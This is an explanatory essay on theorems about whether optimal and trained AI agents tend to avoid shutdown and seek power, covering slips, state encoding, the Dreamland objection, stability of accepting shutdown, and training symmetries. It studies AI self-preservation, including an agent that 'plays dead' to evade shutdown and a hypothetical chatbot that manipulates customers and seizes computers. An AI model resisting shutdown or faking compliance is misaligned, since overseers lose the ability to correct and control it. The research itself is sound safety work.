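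A small change to Pac-Man, the paper's own example, would put it outside the theorems: making at least one ghost always move at random. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost, the game ends on one particular screen with certainty. A copy of that outcome would be another screen that Pac-Man can reach with certainty and stay on. But the screen shows where the ghosts are, so if one always moves at random, no policy can guarantee any particular final screen while Pac-Man is alive. No copy exists, and the corollary about shutdown doesn't apply either, because it needs a second state that the agent can reach with certainty. According to ofer, the theorems cover the real game only because its ghosts never move at random except while they are blue, and blue ghosts can't kill Pac-Man.

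Some random environments still allow an exact copy. Suppose going left leads to one pair of rooms, going right leads to a choice of two pairs, and within each pair the agent ends up in the wrong room 10 percent of the time. Swapping the left pair with one of the right pairs then gives an exact copy. Shutdown is a harder case because its outcome is often certain, while the consequences of continuing to run are not.

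In reply to ofer, Turner sketched an argument that the theorems should approximately hold in an environment that almost has the required symmetries. If rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that an action is optimal should change only gradually as the available visit distributions change. An action that is optimal for nearly all reward functions should therefore remain so after a slight change in those distributions, and most orbits should still favor it.

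### An agent that sometimes slips

A small example can test this reply. Going left always takes the agent to x. Going right lets it aim for y or z, but with probability e, which is less than one half, it lands in the other one. All three outcomes are permanent, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. The right side contains a copy of the left only if e is zero, because otherwise the agent can't reach y or z with certainty.

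Going right is worth (1 − e) times the higher of the two rewards at y and z, plus e times the lower. Suppose the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that the reward at x falls below any number v in that range is v itself, so the chance that right is optimal equals the expected value of going right:

(1 − e)·2/3 + e·1/3 = 2/3 − e/3.

This is 0.667 without slips and 0.633 if the agent slips 10 percent of the time. For this average, Turner's reply is correct.

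However, the theorem covers the orbit of every reward function. One example has rewards 1, 0.95 and 0, with e = 0.1. Each row below stands for two of the six permutations, since y and z are interchangeable.

| Reward at x | Rewards at y and z | Value of going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 0 | 0.855 | Left |
| 0.95 | 1 and 0 | 0.900 | Left |
| 0 | 1 and 0.95 | 0.995 | Right |

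Left wins four to two, so the orbit-majority claim is false here. Without slips, the second row would favor right. Making slips rarer doesn't make the claim true, because for any e above zero, a middle reward between 1 − e and 1 has the same effect.

The smooth average is consistent with the failed majority. The middle of three uniformly drawn rewards is equally likely to lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so it lies in the top tenth of that range 10 percent of the time. At e = 0.1, 10 percent of orbits therefore favor left by four to two, and the other 90 percent favor right by four to two. Turner was right to expect most orbits to agree, but whether they do depends on how we draw the reward functions, whereas the original theorem applied to any function a designer might write.

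Designers could easily write one of the exceptions. Suppose a designer gives 100 equally good outcomes a reward of 1 and a single failure a reward of 0. Going left leads to one of these 101 outcomes for certain, while going right lets the agent aim at any of the other hundred. Without slips, left and right tie in 100 members of the orbit and right is better in one, so the orbit-majority claim holds only because it ignores ties. Now suppose that the agent, after going right, occasionally slips to a random outcome other than the one it aimed at. Whenever left leads to a good outcome, going right carries a small risk of the failure, so left is better in 100 members of the orbit and right in only one. If each reward were instead drawn uniformly at random, right would still be optimal about 94 percent of the time with 10 percent slips.

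A weaker conclusion does hold for every reward function. Let S be the smaller set of long-run behaviors and L the larger, as in the proof of the original theorem, and suppose that L contains a copy of S except that a share e of the agent's time may be in the wrong states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, misplacing a share e changes the average reward by at most e. The two inequalities that relied on the copy become

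L(φ·R) ≥ S(R) − e and L(R) ≥ S(φ·R) − e.

If R favors the smaller set by more than 2e, then φ·R must favor the larger one. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one by more than 2e. In the table, left is ahead by at most 0.145, and right by 0.995. As in the sloping corridor, a small mismatch changes the values only slightly but can reverse a close decision.

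None of this helps if the randomness is large. Suppose each final screen's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A Pac-Man player with almost no influence over the final screen then has an expected reward near one half, and a guaranteed death screen has a higher reward than that about half the time. So whether the theorem's conclusion approximately holds depends on how well the agent can steer toward particular outcomes.

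### What counts as one state

The count of outcomes also depends on how the model divides the world into states. With one shutdown state and two rooms, survival was optimal in four of the six arrangements of three different rewards. With four distinguishable shutdown states and the same two rooms, shutdown would be optimal in two thirds of the arrangements, because the highest of the six rewards would fall on a shutdown state.

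Including the time of an event in the state can by itself change how many arrangements of reward favor survival. Suppose an agent has ten opportunities to shut down, and ten places to settle if it uses none of them. If all ten opportunities lead to the same shutdown state, an agent that maximizes average reward survives in ten elevenths of the arrangements. If the state includes the time of shutdown, there are ten shutdown states, and the agent survives in only half of the arrangements.

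ofer gives the example of a student who describes every action they take in a blog that no one reads. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, two different histories can never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. A choice that closes off most of the student's career would not reduce their POWER, because they can go on writing different blog entries.

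Turner once agreed that the theorems need subjective modeling decisions, but he later came to think this was wrong. The encoding of an agent's observations, the encoding of its actions, and the way the environment behaves together determine the MDP. Whether Pac-Man's death screen is really an astronomical number of different states is therefore a factual question about the agent's inputs, and Turner says that it is not. If it were, he added, optimal policies really would tend to die immediately.

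Another commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the agent's design. A designer could give a Pac-Man agent three states for the start, death, and survival. Death and survival would then have one outcome each, so neither would be favored. Turner accepted that a problem can have more than one reasonable encoding, but maintained that no subjective choice remains once the architecture is fixed.

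For an agent that already exists, Turner's position seems right. It is less useful for predicting what future agents will do, because the forecaster must also guess the encoding. Some realistic encodings also resemble the blog. In an exchange with Turner, ofer described a sales chatbot whose state includes everything written so far, and which can keep writing even after the customer has closed the window. Every message leads to a different state, and nothing in the environment can reduce the number of messages available later. Turner agreed that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in such an environment.

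But ofer pointed out that if the reward is the amount the customer pays, the best policy might still be to manipulate the customer and seize control of computers. Turner answered that this example concerned a single reward function, while his claim was about most of them. Both are right, so the lack of a general tendency is no evidence that this particular chatbot would be safe. If someone can end the conversation, though, shutdown removes branches from the tree, and the count again favors continuing.

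### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on the dependence on states. He takes Turner and colleagues' small environment and replaces its terminal state, which represents shutdown, with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state could represent a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

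A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or right. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions. With 97 Dreamland states in which the agent can also stay, an agent that maximizes average reward under independent uniform rewards would choose Dreamland about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for the original terminal state.

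Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger needn't last, because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he argues that they would have to abandon the counting argument to make it. If a huge network of states can be equivalent to a single shutdown state, we can't infer much about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

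Turner's answer about Pac-Man seems to commit him to the first option, since he accepted that enough distinguishable death screens would make dying optimal for most reward functions. But this doesn't give designers the easy fix that Thorstad describes, because adding Dreamland to an environment leaves the rewards for everything else unchanged. If the designer's reward function gives no reward for counting sheep, an agent that can get more reward elsewhere will stay out of Dreamland. Most of the reward functions that favor Dreamland are permutations that assign to counting sheep the reward that the original assigns to something else. (Thorstad objects separately that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them.) A designer who did reward Dreamland enough to attract the agent would have an agent that does no work.

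The second option is more plausible, but it requires a new argument. The argument could be that differences among the outcomes available to a running agent affect many goals, while differences among ways of counting sheep don't. That may well be true of the goals people give to machines, but it is a claim about those goals. Permuting rewards among states can't establish it, because a permutation treats every state alike.

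### Overlapping futures

Turner and colleagues suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it strictly reduces the agent's options. In response, ofer proposed an involution that switches whether the vase is broken in every state. It turns each reward function that favors an intact vase into one that favors a broken vase, so neither kind can outnumber the other. Turner replied that most agents might still break the vase eventually. He meant only that they wouldn't break it immediately, because leaving it intact lets them break it later.

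The answer depends on whether breaking the vase now and breaking it later lead to the same state. If they do, the agent can break the vase now, leave it intact forever, or leave it for one step and then break it. Swapping "intact" with "broken" shows that the options after leaving the vase include a copy of the options after breaking it, so Proposition 6.9 applies. But an agent that discounts future rewards will break the vase at once if it prefers the vase broken, and never break it if it has the opposite preference. Each choice is best in half of the arrangements. Waiting and then breaking the vase is never the unique best option, so the proposition guarantees only a tie.

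If the two ways of breaking the vase instead leave permanently different states, perhaps with the pieces in different places, there are three final outcomes, and two of them require the agent to leave the vase alone for now. A sufficiently patient agent does so under four of the six ways of assigning three different rewards to these outcomes. So ofer's objection holds in the first model and Turner's reply in the second.

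Overlap has another effect in ofer's example of a one-way street, where a car can stay where it is or move forward, and the last position represents shutdown. As in the row of three rooms, a patient agent should stay only if its current position has the highest reward of all those it can still reach. With five positions and independent uniform rewards, the probability of this is 1/5 at the first position, 1/4 at the second and 1/3 at the third. So at each of these positions, moving toward shutdown is optimal under most reward functions.

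Turner pointed out that the theorem about average reward doesn't favor staying here, because the futures overlap. The corollary about shutdown still applies, and four fifths of the reward functions favor stopping before the last position. But an observer who watched a single step would usually see the car move closer to shutdown.

### What the agent cannot see

The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. When it doesn't, an option can be worth less to it than a map of the environment suggests. Suppose the agent from the slip example never slips but can't tell the door to y from the door to z. Whichever door it chooses, it is equally likely to reach y or z. This is the same as slipping half the time, so the probability that right is optimal falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

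One standard remedy is to include the agent's memory in the state. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, note that an ordinary MDP can nearly replicate the behavior of a partially observable one. They also suggest treating memory as part of the state when an agent keeps learning. This works for their purposes but creates a problem for arguments that permute rewards. An agent with a complete memory is in a different state after each history, as in the blog example. Permuting rewards among those states can also mean rewarding the agent for what it remembers instead of what happened.

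### When accepting shutdown is stable

The theorems about permuted rewards concern large collections of goals. Gunter and colleagues instead start with an MDP in which the agent does shut down, and ask whether it would still shut down if the MDP changed slightly. They represent shutdown by a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave. The safe states could also be ones in which the agent has handed control to humans.

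Their first result covers policies that are close to optimal for a known reward function. They compare MDPs using a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads with similar probabilities to states that are themselves close. For example, suppose every policy within 0.1 of the optimal value reaches a safe state in an expected 50 steps or fewer. Then, in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within 0.05 of the optimal value reaches one in an expected 51 steps or fewer, provided one further condition holds.

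The condition is that no unsafe state may be almost indistinguishable from a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show what can happen without it by adding a state in which the agent "plays dead" and redirecting every transition that used to lead to shutdown into that state. Its rewards are almost the same as those for shutdown, but one action gives the agent a tiny chance of escaping at each step. The agent behaves as before until it should shut down, then enters the new state instead. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand, it stays there for about a thousand steps on average before becoming active again. The change to the MDP is very small under the metric, yet no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state.

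The theorem avoids the sudden reversal in the slip example because it requires every nearly optimal policy to shut down, not just the best one. A policy that resists shutdown must therefore earn noticeably less reward, and a small enough change can't make up the difference. The result still guarantees less than it may appear to, because an agent can count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while before shutting down. Almost any MDP also counts as safe if every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown, because the expected time to shutdown is then at most a million steps. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the changes their theorem permits may be extremely small.

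Their second result is for a fixed policy, which needn't be optimal for anything. They apply it to language models by treating each possible token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The states are embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents its input, along with facts about the world that the model can't see. For small enough changes to the MDP, the probability of eventually reaching a safe state falls by at most

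(size of the change) · k·(1 + k) · (number of safe states), where k = 1/(1 − λ).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the unsafe states from which shutdown is still possible. Roughly, k measures how many steps the agent can spend in those states. If λ is 0.99, k is 100. With one safe state, a change of size one millionth can lower the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point.

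That limit is strict because the size of a change is a sum over all combinations of state, action and next state, plus a term for shifts in the embeddings. A language model has an enormous number of possible inputs, so even modest differences between testing and deployment could exceed what the theorem allows. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because a model that is better at telling testing from deployment will place the embeddings of the two kinds of input further apart. Gunter and colleagues note that developers can at least measure this distance directly.

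## When a training procedure has a symmetry and a single trained agent does not

An optimal policy depends only on the environment and the reward function, but a trained policy also depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the data. If the whole training procedure has a symmetry, we can draw conclusions about the distribution of policies that many training runs would produce, even if each policy is asymmetric.

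### Why gradient steps commute with rotations

Let w be the list of a network's weights, D its training data and L(w; D) the loss, the number that training reduces. Suppose that a transformation g of the data has a matching transformation T of the weights, so that applying both leaves the loss unchanged:

L(T·w; g·D) = L(w; D).

In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, and any rotation of the inputs can be matched by a change to that layer's weights. The layer computes W·x. If we rotate each input x by R and replace W with W·R⁻¹, the two rotations cancel and the network's outputs stay the same.

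Gradient descent replaces w with w − η·∇L(w; D), where ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. If T is a rotation, a reflection or a permutation, differentiating the first equation gives

∇L(T·w; g·D) = T·∇L(w; D),

and therefore

T·w − η·∇L(T·w; g·D) = T·(w − η·∇L(w; D)).

So transforming the weights and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming the weights. This holds for every later step too.

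It fails if T rescales the weights. Suppose a network with one weight predicts w·x, and the right answer is 0. With x = 1 and w = 1, one step on the squared error with η = 0.1 lowers w to 0.8. If we instead measure x in units half as large, then x = 2 and w = 0.5. The prediction is still 1, but the gradient is 4 instead of 2, so the step lowers w to 0.1 rather than to 0.4, which is half of 0.8. Changing the units can therefore change what gradient descent learns.

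Training usually starts from random weights. If the starting distribution is also unchanged by T, then training on the transformed data is as likely to produce each transformed network as training on the original data is to produce the original network. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* for any step-by-step training method that meets three conditions: the weights have a matching transformation, each update commutes with it, and the starting distribution is symmetric. Fully connected networks meet all three for rotations if their first-layer weights start as independent draws from the same normal distribution centered on zero.

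This property is equivariance of the training procedure, which *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) distinguishes from equivariance of the architecture. A trained fully connected network may respond quite differently to an input and to its rotated copy. But if the training data are symmetric, so that g·D = D, each trained network is exactly as probable as its transformed version.

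### Two identical levers

Suppose two players each choose lever A or lever B. Both receive 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. If the first player chooses A with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected reward is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Exchanging the levers turns p into 1 − p and q into 1 − q, which leaves J unchanged. Both players learn by gradient ascent, which repeats the updates

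p → p + η(2q − 1) and q → q + η(2p − 1),

with any value above 1 or below 0 moved back to 1 or 0.

At p = q = 1/2 both gradients are zero, so players who start there stay there and earn 1/2 on average. This point is unstable. Adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies p + q − 1 by 1 + 2η, and subtracting them shows that it multiplies p − q by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, players who start at p = 0.51 and q = 0.50 both choose A every time after 26 steps. If p starts at 0.49 instead, they settle on B in the same number of steps.

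The players settle on lever A whenever p + q starts above 1. If p and q start as independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens in half of the runs. The symmetry alone proves that the players settle on A and B equally often, but we need the calculation to prove that they settle on a lever at all. The average policy over all runs chooses each lever half of the time, but no trained pair behaves this way, and a pair that did would earn only half as much.

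If matching on A earns a reward of 1.01 instead of 1, the only optimal pair of policies always chooses A. But the outcome of training hardly changes, because the agents end up choosing A whenever p + q starts above about 0.995, which happens in 50.5 percent of runs. An asymmetry in the rewards can therefore determine the optimal policy and still have almost no effect on what training produces.

A bias in the starting point can matter far more. Suppose both levers again give a reward of 1, but p and q start from bell curves with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Lever A then wins in about 92 percent of runs. The bias is small compared with 1, but its effect depends on its size relative to the random variation between runs, and here the two are similar.

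### The average of many networks

Researchers can check this kind of symmetry in ordinary neural networks by averaging the predictions of many training runs. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, consider infinitely wide networks whose training data include every transformed copy of every example. They prove that the average prediction over all random initializations is equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, although the individual networks are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this to networks of finite width that train on randomly transformed examples. The extension requires that the distribution of initializations be symmetric and that the architecture include the transformed version of every network it allows.

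The same paper tests the result on ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks trained to classify handwritten digits in four orientations. For each test image, the researchers counted how many of the four orientations the ensemble labeled the same as the upright one. One ensemble averaged 3.97 out of 4 for digits and 3.89 for photographs of objects, which the networks had never trained on. A second ensemble, whose filters had a shape that changes under a quarter turn, averaged 3.91 and 3.66. The theorem predicts exactly 4 for the first ensemble, but only for an average over infinitely many networks. It doesn't cover the second, and the researchers could only partly explain why that ensemble came so close to invariance.

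An average can be symmetric even when its members are not, but the members can be symmetric too. If a symmetric task has a single best predictor, any network that reaches it is equivariant, just as a unique optimal policy must be. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) describes two learning problems in which the lowest-loss networks it studies have the symmetries of the data. Training can also preserve a symmetry present at the start, as with the players at p = q = 1/2. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for networks that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. If that distribution is exactly symmetric at the start, it stays symmetric under gradient descent on the augmented data.

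### What symmetric training cannot learn

A symmetric procedure can also be unable to learn certain tasks. Li and colleagues give an example with d inputs. In each training example, one input is +1 or −1, the others are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero input. With fewer than d/2 training examples, the nonzero input in at least half of the test cases is one that was 0 throughout training. Flipping the sign of that input leaves the training data unchanged but reverses the test case. A procedure that is equivariant under such flips must therefore predict "positive" with the same probability for the test case and its reverse. Since their correct labels are opposite, the procedure is wrong half the time on these cases, and so on at least a quarter of all test cases. With 1,000 inputs, it has this error rate even after 499 examples, although adding up the inputs would always give the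 right answer.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) had already proved a limit of this kind for tasks with many irrelevant inputs. It applies to any procedure whose prediction probabilities don't change when the training inputs and the test input are all rotated together. For every such procedure, there is a task in which the label depends only on whether the first of n inputs exceeds a threshold, yet the procedure needs on the order of n/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, for ε below 1/8 and a chance of failure below 1 percent. The symmetry means that the procedure has no built-in preference for the direction of the first input over any other direction.

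A procedure without the symmetry can do much better. Logistic regression is a simple method for yes-or-no prediction, and designers often add a penalty to keep its weights small. A rotation leaves the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, unchanged but can change the L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values. Ng proves that with the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, Ng increased the total number of inputs to 1,000. The error rapidly approached one half with the L2 penalty but stayed very low with the L1 penalty.

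Ng's theorem allows the hard task to differ from one procedure to another, so Li and colleagues construct a single task that is hard for all of them. Its 2d inputs are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the label shows whether the first d inputs have a larger sum of squares than the last d. To get below a certain fixed error rate, any procedure that is equivariant under rotations and reflections needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d², while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

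The proof is a counting argument. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so an equivariant procedure that can learn this task can also learn every rotated version of it. The number of clearly different versions is at least a constant raised to the power d(d − 1)/2. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information about which version is correct, so the procedure needs on the order of d² labels. The limit applies to fully connected networks of any depth and width if their training has the symmetry. A wide enough fully connected network could represent the convolutional solution exactly, so the limit comes from the training procedure.

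Procedures with less symmetry have weaker limits. Suppose d pixels form a ring, and the task is to tell two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with one pixel between them. Li and colleagues prove that a procedure that is equivariant only under permutations of the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error rate of 25 percent. With 1,000 pixels, that is 100 examples. Nine examples are enough to be 99 percent sure that any two-layer convolutional network that fits them makes no errors, however many pixels there are.

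Abbe and Boix-Adserà limit the number of training steps instead. They study gradient descent with random noise added to each step and with a cap on the size of the network's gradients. They also assume that the distribution of inputs is symmetric. Their bound depends on a number C, the G-alignment, which measures how well a single function can correlate with the transformed versions of the target function. The probability that k steps bring the loss at least ε below that of a trivial constant prediction is at most

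ηR√(kC)/(2τ) + C/ε,

where R is the cap on the gradients and τ is the size of the noise. If C is tiny, no single function resembles many of the transformed targets, and training makes almost no progress.

For example, let 100 inputs each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the target be the product of ten particular inputs. A fully connected network whose starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative is not biased toward any particular ten inputs. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, and C is 1 divided by that number. If ηR/τ = 1, the chance that a million steps reduce the loss from 1 to 0.99 or less is at most about one in 8,000.

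A second theorem covers stochastic gradient descent without the added noise. The target is the sum of the inputs modulo 8, and the labels contain random errors. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that fully connected networks with symmetric starting weights can't learn this target accurately in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, learning parities with noise, is hard.

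They acknowledge that real data usually aren't symmetric, so their results may not apply there. Symmetry also doesn't explain every failure. In earlier experiments, fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights couldn't learn the product of all the inputs. Reordering the inputs leaves this product unchanged, and flipping their signs can at most flip its sign, so C is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out learning it.

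### What breaks the symmetry of training

The optimizer determines which transformations commute with an update. Li and colleagues list these combinations for fully connected networks:

| Transformation of the inputs | Optimizers that respect it | Starting weights of the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero |
| Permutations | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, with the same distribution |
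| Rotations and reflections | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent draws from the same bell curve |
| All invertible linear maps | Newton's method | All zero |

Gradient descent also respects sign flips and permutations, which are special cases of rotations and reflections.

The Adam optimizer rescales the step for each weight separately. A simplified version moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), the step is along (1, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the gradient is about (1.4, 2.8) and the step is still along (1, 1), but rotating the original step would put it along (0, 1). Exchanging the two weights causes no such mismatch.

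DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show that this can change what a network learns. They trained networks to separate points from three clusters in a plane. Adam found a curved boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent found a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also found a straight line, which was worse than gradient descent's. A change of coordinates derived from typical gradients restored the equivariance, and Adam again found the curved boundary. They proved their theorem for the simplified version of Adam and ran experiments on both versions.

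The architecture can remove further symmetries, often on purpose. The limits above don't apply to convolutional networks, because they treat neighboring pixels differently from distant ones. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that training a transformer is equivariant under reordering its tokens if it has no positional embeddings (extra inputs that mark each token's place) and its starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding positional embeddings with fixed values can break this symmetry by giving each place its own marker. Language models usually represent word order in some way, because the meaning of a sentence depends on it.

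Pretraining replaces random starting weights with one particular set. In the lever game, players who start with p = q = 0.6 settle on A in every run. Pretraining and later training together may still be equivariant, but only under a transformation that also applies to the pretraining data. Swapping the names of two levers in a game doesn't swap those names throughout the text a language model learned from, so the model's preference for one name can persist.

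The order of the data can also favor one side. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch, and a batch from a symmetric dataset is usually not symmetric. These asymmetries balance out over all possible random orders. The proof about finite-width ensembles needs only this balance, not symmetry in each batch. But if every run uses the same order, the asymmetries can push all the runs the same way.

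An agent that collects its own data can magnify such accidents. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, A and B, that both always give a reward of 1. It keeps a score for each lever, starting at 1. At each step, it pulls a lever with probability proportional to its score, then adds the reward to that score. If the first pull is A, the chance that the next one is also A rises from one half to two thirds. This process is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. Over time, the share of pulls on A converges to a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

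The distribution of agents is still symmetric, but nearly every agent has a lasting preference that comes largely from its first few pulls. If A's score starts at 2 instead, A becomes the more frequent choice in three quarters of runs. So training agents on data they collect themselves isn't enough to make the procedure favor A, but it can turn a small difference from another source into a large one. The asymmetries that Mittal and colleagues saw growing in robots during training may have a similar cause.

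### Symmetries that leave behavior unchanged

Exchanging the levers turns a pair that chooses A into a pair that chooses B, but many transformations of a network's weights don't change its behavior. For example, exchanging two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output the same for every input. Such exchanges can put a layer of 100 neurons in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders.

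*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) applies the argument about starting distributions to rearrangements of the neurons in a layer. If such a rearrangement leaves the starting distribution unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of trained weights unchanged. This is useful for building a system that generates weights, but it doesn't constrain what the trained networks do, because rearranging a network's neurons in this way doesn't change its behavior.

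Continuous symmetries of the weights lead to conserved quantities, as in Noether's theorem. Suppose a network computes w₂·w₁·x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves its output unchanged. The loss depends only on the product c = w₁w₂, so if the steps are infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = −L′(c)·w₂ and dw₂/dt = −L′(c)·w₁,

where L′(c) is the slope of the loss. Then w₁² − w₂² stays constant, because its rate of change is −2L′(c)·w₁w₂ + 2L′(c)·w₁w₂ = 0.

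*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives conservation laws for three common symmetries, including those of softmax and batch normalization. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, which stay the same if all the scores rise equally. This symmetry conserves certain sums of weights. Batch normalization rescales the input to a neuron and so cancels any overall scaling of its weights. This symmetry conserves the length of the weight vector. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives these and other known laws from a single identity. For a symmetry, this identity means that the gradient is always at right angles to the direction in which the symmetry moves the weights.

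Real training takes finite steps, which break some of these laws by a predictable amount. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²L′(c)². With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, L′(c) = 1 and η = 0.1, one step reduces this difference from 3 to 2.97. With batch normalization, a step at right angles to the weight vector makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, counteracts this growth. Kunin and colleagues calculated these effects for VGG-16, a large image-recognition network, and their predictions matched the measured values almost perfectly. For one version of the network, their equations describe 12,751 combinations of weights.

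We can't read the network's behavior directly from any of these quantities. The weights (2, 1) and (8, 0.25) both compute 2x, although w₁² − w₂² is 3 for one and almost 64 for the other. But the difference can matter if training continues. If the correct product is 1, one gradient descent step on half the squared error with η = 0.01 lowers the first network's product from 2 to 1.95 and the second's to 1.36. The networks diverge because rescaling weights is a stretch, which doesn't commute with gradient descent. Exchanging neurons is a permutation, which does commute with it, so two networks that differ only in this way stay equivalent if they train on the same data in the same order.

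Weight symmetries may also influence how complex a function the network learns. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network can do no more than a network with fewer neurons. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that learning proceeds largely by jumps between more and less symmetric states. In one experiment, they started a network with neurons whose weights were very small and nearly identical. The loss fell rapidly around the times when pairs of neurons became clearly different, and stayed nearly flat in between.

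This agreement in timing fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove that symmetry breaking causes the jumps. Even if it does, the hypothesis can't predict which lever a trained agent will choose, because it concerns the complexity of what a network learns, and always choosing A and always choosing B are equally complex.

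## Extending the theorems from optimal agents to training procedures

A theorem about optimal policies may not hold for trained ones, as the lever game illustrates. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and considers only how a decision or training procedure responds to permutations of its parameters, such as its reward function.

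### Retargetability

Suppose a procedure f takes a parameter θ, usually a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A be one set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and B another, such as everything an agent can do if it keeps running. The procedure favors A at θ if f(A | θ), the probability of an outcome in A, is higher than f(B | θ).

The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter at which it favors A into one at which it favors B. It is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

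1. If f favors A at θ, then it favors B at every φᵢ·θ.
2. Every such φᵢ·θ belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter. If f favors A at both θ and θ′, then φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n parameters in every orbit then favor B for each one that favors A. To prove it, let N be the set of parameters in the orbit at which f favors A. A permutation never sends two parameters to the same place, so each of the n copies φ₁·N, …, φₙ·N is as large as N. By the first two conditions, every parameter in these copies favors B and belongs to the set under consideration. By the third condition, the copies don't overlap, so together they contain n times as many parameters as N. Ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit therefore favors B.

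In the earlier example with shutdown and two rooms, two of the six arrangements favor shutdown. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A turns these into two that favor survival, and swapping the rewards of shutdown and room B turns them into the other two. The theorem therefore guarantees a ratio of at least two to one, which matches the exact count. The proof by Turner and colleagues used only one swap and guaranteed a ratio of at least one to one. Without the third condition, which prevents double counting, we could list the same swap a hundred times and wrongly conclude that the ratio is at least a hundred to one.

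An appendix strengthens the earlier result about shutdown in the same way. If an agent that maximizes average reward can reach n other states with certainty and stay in them, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in each orbit, ignoring ties. In the small environment with L1, R1 and R2, this bound is three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

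### Procedures that do not optimize

The theorem doesn't require the procedure to be good at getting reward. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and finishes with a cherry, or he survives and finishes with an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows, for each of five procedures, how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death.

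| Procedure | Favors survival | Tie | Favors death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of the result for procedures that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. It requires that B contain n copies of A and that the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. When these conditions hold, an agent that minimizes expected utility avoids shutdown for most utility functions, just as a maximizer does.

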